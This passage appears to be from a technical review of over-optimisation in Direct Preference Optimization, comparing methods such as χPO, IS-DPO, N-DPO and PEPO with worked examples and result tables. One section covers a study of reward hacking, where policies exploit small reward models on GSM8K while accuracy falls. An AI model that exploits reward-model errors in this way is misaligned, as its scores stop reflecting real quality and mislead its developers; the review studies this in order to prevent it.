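Huang and colleagues trained Pythia 1B on the Reddit summaries and used GPT-4o as the judge. The figures are average win rates over three seeds.

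| β | Passes through the data | χPO (%) | DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

χPO prevented the collapse at the lower β. Its best result, though, was no better than DPO's within the margin of error, and at the higher β it also got worse after four passes. The same β also allows χPO much less movement, and its KL divergence was far lower. The table therefore shows that χPO tolerates a badly chosen β or too much training. It doesn't show that χPO writes better summaries than DPO at a given distance from the reference model.

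*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) objects to using one β for every pair. Its method, ε-DPO, estimates how well the current policy would separate the two responses in a pair under a slightly smaller or larger β, by extrapolating from the reference model's logits through the policy's. The method lowers β for that pair if a smaller value would separate the responses better, and raises it if a larger value would. The average β over the batch becomes the new starting value.

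For single-token responses, this rule amounts to lowering β whenever the implicit reward already ranks the pair correctly. ε-DPO therefore lets the policy move further on such pairs, the opposite of χPO's conservative approach. Yet Lee and colleagues report that ε-DPO beat most variants of DPO on chatbot benchmarks, and that it used KL divergence more efficiently than a method that periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy. Evidently, DPO can be improved without making the penalty uniformly stronger.

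### Reweighting the recorded pairs

Nguyen and colleagues attribute over-optimisation to the source of the preference pairs. At the start of training, DPO's loss is approximately the sum of a term that widens the gap between the two log-ratios and a term proportional to the square of that gap. If the pairs came from the current policy, the squared term would have the same gradient as a KL penalty, up to a constant. But recorded pairs come from an earlier model, so the two gradients match less closely as the policy moves away from that model.

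Nguyen and colleagues go further and argue that on recorded pairs the squared term pushes probability towards responses outside the data. Part of its gradient lowers the probability of every recorded response, but another part includes an equal upward push that cancels this. The rest of the gradient draws the log-ratios of recorded responses towards one another without constraining their overall level. So the squared term doesn't by itself move probability away from the recorded responses, but it doesn't prevent that either.

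Their remedy, IS-DPO, uses importance sampling, which reweights samples from one distribution to stand in for samples from another. The loss for each pair is

−w log σ(β log z_w − β log z_l), where w is z_w × z_l, capped at a constant.

A pair of responses counts for less when the policy has become unlikely to write them. In the running example, the policy that gives A and B probabilities of 0.01 each has ratios of 0.02 and 0.04, so the pair has a weight of 0.02 × 0.04 = 0.0008. The weight has to stay outside the gradient, as it does in Nguyen and colleagues' theorem, because otherwise training could reduce the loss just by making both responses unlikely.

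By the theorem, IS-DPO's loss without the cap is an unbiased estimate of the loss on fresh responses from the policy. The estimate is accurate only if the data contain the responses that the policy now produces. In the example, C has 98 per cent of the probability, and reweighting A and B can't show whether C is good. The weighting stops the policy from moving further but doesn't undo the movement that has already happened.

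In Nguyen and colleagues' gold-model experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, DPO's win rate peaked early at β = 0.01. IS-DPO's win rate kept rising or levelled off over two passes through the data, with a much smaller KL divergence than DPO's. At β = 0.1, IS-DPO moved further from the reference model than the other methods and still had the highest win rate. With the best cap they tried, it won about 92 per cent of comparisons with the dataset's preferred summaries. At both values of β, it tended to stop where the square root of the KL divergence was about 5.5.

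Nguyen and colleagues compare the effect to early stopping, because the average weight falls during training and fewer pairs affect the policy. But at β = 0.1 IS-DPO gained by moving further, which should not have happened if it only slowed the policy down. This supports the explanation that DPO over-optimises because it keeps learning from pairs that no longer resemble the policy's output.

The advantage was smaller outside this controlled setting. When the models were trained for one pass through Anthropic's dialogues with β at 0.05, GPT-4 preferred IS-DPO's answers to the dataset's chosen responses 74.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.1 per cent for DPO and 67.2 per cent for χPO. After training on UltraFeedback, IS-DPO scored 6.3 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, DPO 5.8 per cent and χPO 6.9 per cent.

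### Preserving the pair's total probability

Im and colleagues extend their explanation of likelihood displacement, the absence of the partition function from the loss, to over-optimisation. Their method, N-DPO, tries to keep the recorded pair's total probability constant. It uses log-probabilities averaged over each response's tokens and adds the penalty

λ [log((p_θ(y_w) + p_θ(y_l)) / (p_ref(y_w) + p_ref(y_l)))]²,

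where p(y) is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in y.

For single-token responses, the penalty works as intended. If people compare only A and B in the running example, and B wins two times out of three, N-DPO has a single minimum, whereas DPO has many. At that minimum, A and B each have a probability of 0.375 and C keeps its original 0.25. But the penalty would also stop C from reaching the 0.5 that its reward justifies. If C stood for many responses, only their total probability would be fixed, so a harmful response could still gain probability while a good one lost it.

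The link to unseen text is even weaker for long responses. If a response has 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5, the whole response has a probability of about 10^−30, so other responses have nearly all the probability before and after training, whatever happens to the pair. In a real model, the penalty therefore keeps the recorded responses about as likely as they were, and it limits changes to other responses only through shared parameters.

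Im and colleagues also tested two methods that raise the preferred response's probability more directly: DPO combined with ordinary imitation of the preferred responses, and DPOP, from the *Smaug* paper. The figures are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback.

| Starting model | Before (%) | DPO (%) | N-DPO (%) | DPO with imitation (%) | DPOP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
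| Mistral 7B | 18.2 | 23.7 | 25.5 | 20.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8 | 21.7 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 15.9 |
| OLMo 7B | 4.5 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 2.7 | 4.4 |

The last two methods did worse than DPO with all three models, though they should have helped if the fall in preferred responses' probability were itself the problem. Huang and colleagues had already proved that adding imitation to DPO doesn't guarantee protection from over-optimisation unless the set of possible policies has a convexity property that language models lack.

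N-DPO's gains on AlpacaEval 2 are modest. With Llama, its relative improvement over DPO was about 15 per cent, although Im and colleagues state that it was more than 20 per cent. It made a bigger difference to general ability. On seven benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, DPO lowered Llama's average score by 3.3 points, while N-DPO raised it by 3.0. Averaging over tokens with the penalty gave better AlpacaEval results than averaging alone. When Im and colleagues added the penalty to SimPO, the win rate rose for OLMo but fell slightly for the other two models. They didn't compare the methods at equal KL divergence or measure the probability of unseen responses, so the results support limiting changes to the model more than any particular account of normalisation.

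### A finite target for the reward

When the labels for a pair all favour the same response, DPO's loss can always be reduced further. The loss also doesn't directly constrain how probability is shared among responses missing from the data. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) uses these two facts to prove that a policy can approach the lowest possible loss while giving almost no probability to any recorded response, provided that no response appears in more than one pair and each has its own parameter. Suppose B always beats A in the running example. A policy that gives A a probability of one in a billion, B one in a thousand and C nearly all the rest has a loss of about 0.0000005.

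Their remedy is to train an explicit reward model first and then fit the implicit reward to it. For any two responses y_1 and y_2 to a prompt, the loss is the squared difference between the two gaps:

[β log z_1 − β log z_2 − (r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2))]².

Every pair now has a finite target, provided the reward model's scores are finite. The pairs also need no human labels, so developers can include responses that nobody has compared, such as C. Fisch and colleagues prove that, with sufficiently diverse pairs, this method has the same optimum as reinforcement learning with that reward model. The policy will also learn any error in the reward model's score for C.

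A second version of the method guards against this by using several reward models that all fit the data and maximising the policy's improvement under the least favourable one. Fisch and colleagues show that this amounts to adding a KL penalty to the squared loss. Both versions performed about as well as earlier methods such as DPO and IPO on unbiased preference data, and significantly better on biased data, especially the second version. This suggests that infinite targets don't cause most of DPO's trouble, since removing them made little difference on unbiased data.

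Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) use an ensemble of policies and no reward model in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. They point out that χPO's guarantee requires the preference data to come from the reference model, and that it often doesn't. The responses in UltraFeedback, for example, come from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders can't obtain.

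Their method, PEPO, divides the comparisons into separate subsets and trains a small set of extra parameters on each, using

−log σ(β log z_w − β log z_l + λ), where λ is positive.

The added constant lets a policy predict a given preference with a smaller gap. PEPO then aligns the policies' implicit rewards on recorded responses and gives each response the lowest reward that any policy assigns it, which is equivalent to giving it the highest energy.

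The running example shows why the alignment matters. Suppose two policies learn from comparisons of A and B alone. One gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the other gives them 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98. Without alignment, taking the lower probability for each response and normalising would give C a probability of 0.83. PEPO first shifts the implicit rewards so that their averages over A and B match, which makes the two policies' rewards for A and B the same. The lower value for C then comes from the first policy, and the result is 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. This is cautious but inaccurate, since C is the best response.

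The combined distribution needs a partition function again, because the lowest probabilities no longer add up to one. PEPO avoids computing this function by drawing a response from one policy and accepting it with a probability that depends on how much the other policies agree. It needs more draws when the policies disagree more. A faster version approximates the normalisation token by token.

Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO needs data covering only one good policy, even when the source of the data is unknown. The proof applies to a finite table of prompts and responses, not to a network that generalises between them. In their experiments, PEPO consistently improved on DPO for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and also performed well at 34 billion. An ensemble can detect errors on which its members differ, but policies that start from the same model may extrapolate in the same way,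 and every member learns a bias that all the data subsets share.

### Fresh responses

The most direct way to constrain unseen responses is to sample them from the policy. Nguyen and colleagues cite Song and colleagues' *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) for the argument that online methods can counteract a shift towards responses outside the data, because they apply the KL penalty to samples from the policy. DPO's loss includes no such samples, so DPO needs recorded data that cover the responses of far more policies than online methods require.

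Fresh responses from the policy can help even without labels. When people compare only A and B, the policy that gives C 98 per cent of the probability has a KL divergence of 1.27, while the policy in the same family that gives C about 26 per cent has a KL divergence of 0.04. All the policies in the family have the same DPO loss, so even a small KL penalty computed on the policy's own responses favours the second one. Learning that C should get 50 per cent requires comparing C with another response. Online DPO makes such comparisons by labelling fresh pairs, usually with a reward model, which requires sampling throughout training.

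Coverage may not fully explain why online training did better than offline training in Tang and colleagues' experiments. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Tang and colleagues tested whether the coverage and quality of the offline data could explain the gap, and found neither explanation convincing. Sampling shows which responses the current policy produces, but the quality of their labels depends on the reward model.

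### Cautious training before online training

Many developers run online training after an offline stage such as DPO. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that a more cautious offline stage makes reward hacking worse online. They trained Qwen3-14B on UltraFeedback using DPO with β at 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. They then trained each policy online on school mathematics problems from GSM8K to raise its average score from three small reward models, while measuring how often its answers were correct.

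The damage score was the area between the reward models' score and accuracy over time, each relative to its starting value, counting only periods when the reward models' score was higher. It rose from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8 across the three values of β, from least to most cautious. Three values in random order would rise steadily one time in six, so the pattern isn't statistically significant, although Sahoo and colleagues report that it is.

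The measure is also hard to interpret. The difference between the two quantities was negative for most of the training, so the score reflects only the periods when it was positive. In the run with the smallest β, the difference fell as low as −3 million, probably because the starting value in the denominator was close to zero. β affected the online stage as well as the offline one, since the online penalty was proportional to it.

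Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a large β makes the policy's responses less varied, and so makes the policy more prone to exploit the reward models. But the three policies had almost the same entropy before online training, between 0.81 and 0.82. The theory doesn't support the suggestion either. Sahoo and colleagues state in the main text that entropy falls as β rises, but conclude in their appendix proof that entropy rises with β. In the running example, the best policy's entropy is 0.008 at β = 0.1 and 1.04 at β = 1, because the policy puts almost all its probability on C when β is small.

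The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer a small β. It does raise the question of what happens when the policy is later trained against another reward model. The guarantees for χPO and PEPO don't answer this, because they cover only the policy at the end of offline training, and later training can exploit errors that did not arise in the first stage.

### Three possible causes

Over-optimisation could come from labels that misrepresent what people want, from log-ratios that can grow without limit, or from the lack of any constraint on unseen responses.

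Tang and colleagues' offline experiment is evidence that over-optimisation requires neither a mismatch between the training labels and the final evaluation nor a loss that widens the reward gap between paired responses without limit. The policies over-optimised even though the same gold model labelled the pairs and judged the results, and the IPO loss set a finite target for each pair's gap. Unseen responses may still be a cause, but so may the small policies' limited capacity.

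Unbounded log-ratios can still make the decline much worse. In Huang and colleagues' experiment with β at 0.005, DPO's win rate fell from 14.7 per cent after one pass over the data to 0.5 per cent after four. A pair that was labelled only once keeps pushing the policy to widen the gap between the two responses, however wide it already is, and each pass repeats the push. χPO's link function makes large increases in probability unnecessary, and its win rate stayed near 50 per cent. With a single pass and an ordinary β, the two methods did equally well.

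Biased labels affect the direction in which the policy moves, so limiting coverage or movement can't correct a bias that appears throughout the recorded pairs. Fisch and colleagues found a clear advantage for their method only on biased data, which suggests that a separate reward model can help with this problem. In *SquareχPO*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) keep χPO's changed link but replace its log loss with a squared error in the predicted probability. A single wrong label can then add at most 1 to the loss, whereas a log loss has no upper limit. They prove guarantees for corrupted labels and for labels randomised to protect privacy.

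The missing constraint on unseen responses is the proposed cause with the broadest support. χPO, IS-DPO, PEPO and fresh sampling all restrict what the policy can do away from the recorded pairs, and each improved on DPO in at least some tests. EPA and MC-PO, which add or select negative responses, fit this pattern less clearly. But nearly all these methods also affect how fast the policy changes, and a slower policy can look better just because training ends before its performance declines. The missing constraint allows unseen responses to gain probability, but which ones do depends on the network's shared parameters.

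A cleaner test would train policies on the same gold-labelled pairs to the same KL divergence, with and without a constraint on responses outside those pairs. Nguyen and colleagues come closest to this, because they plot win rate against KL divergence for several methods under one gold model. But IS-DPO reweights the recorded pairs and adds no information about other responses.
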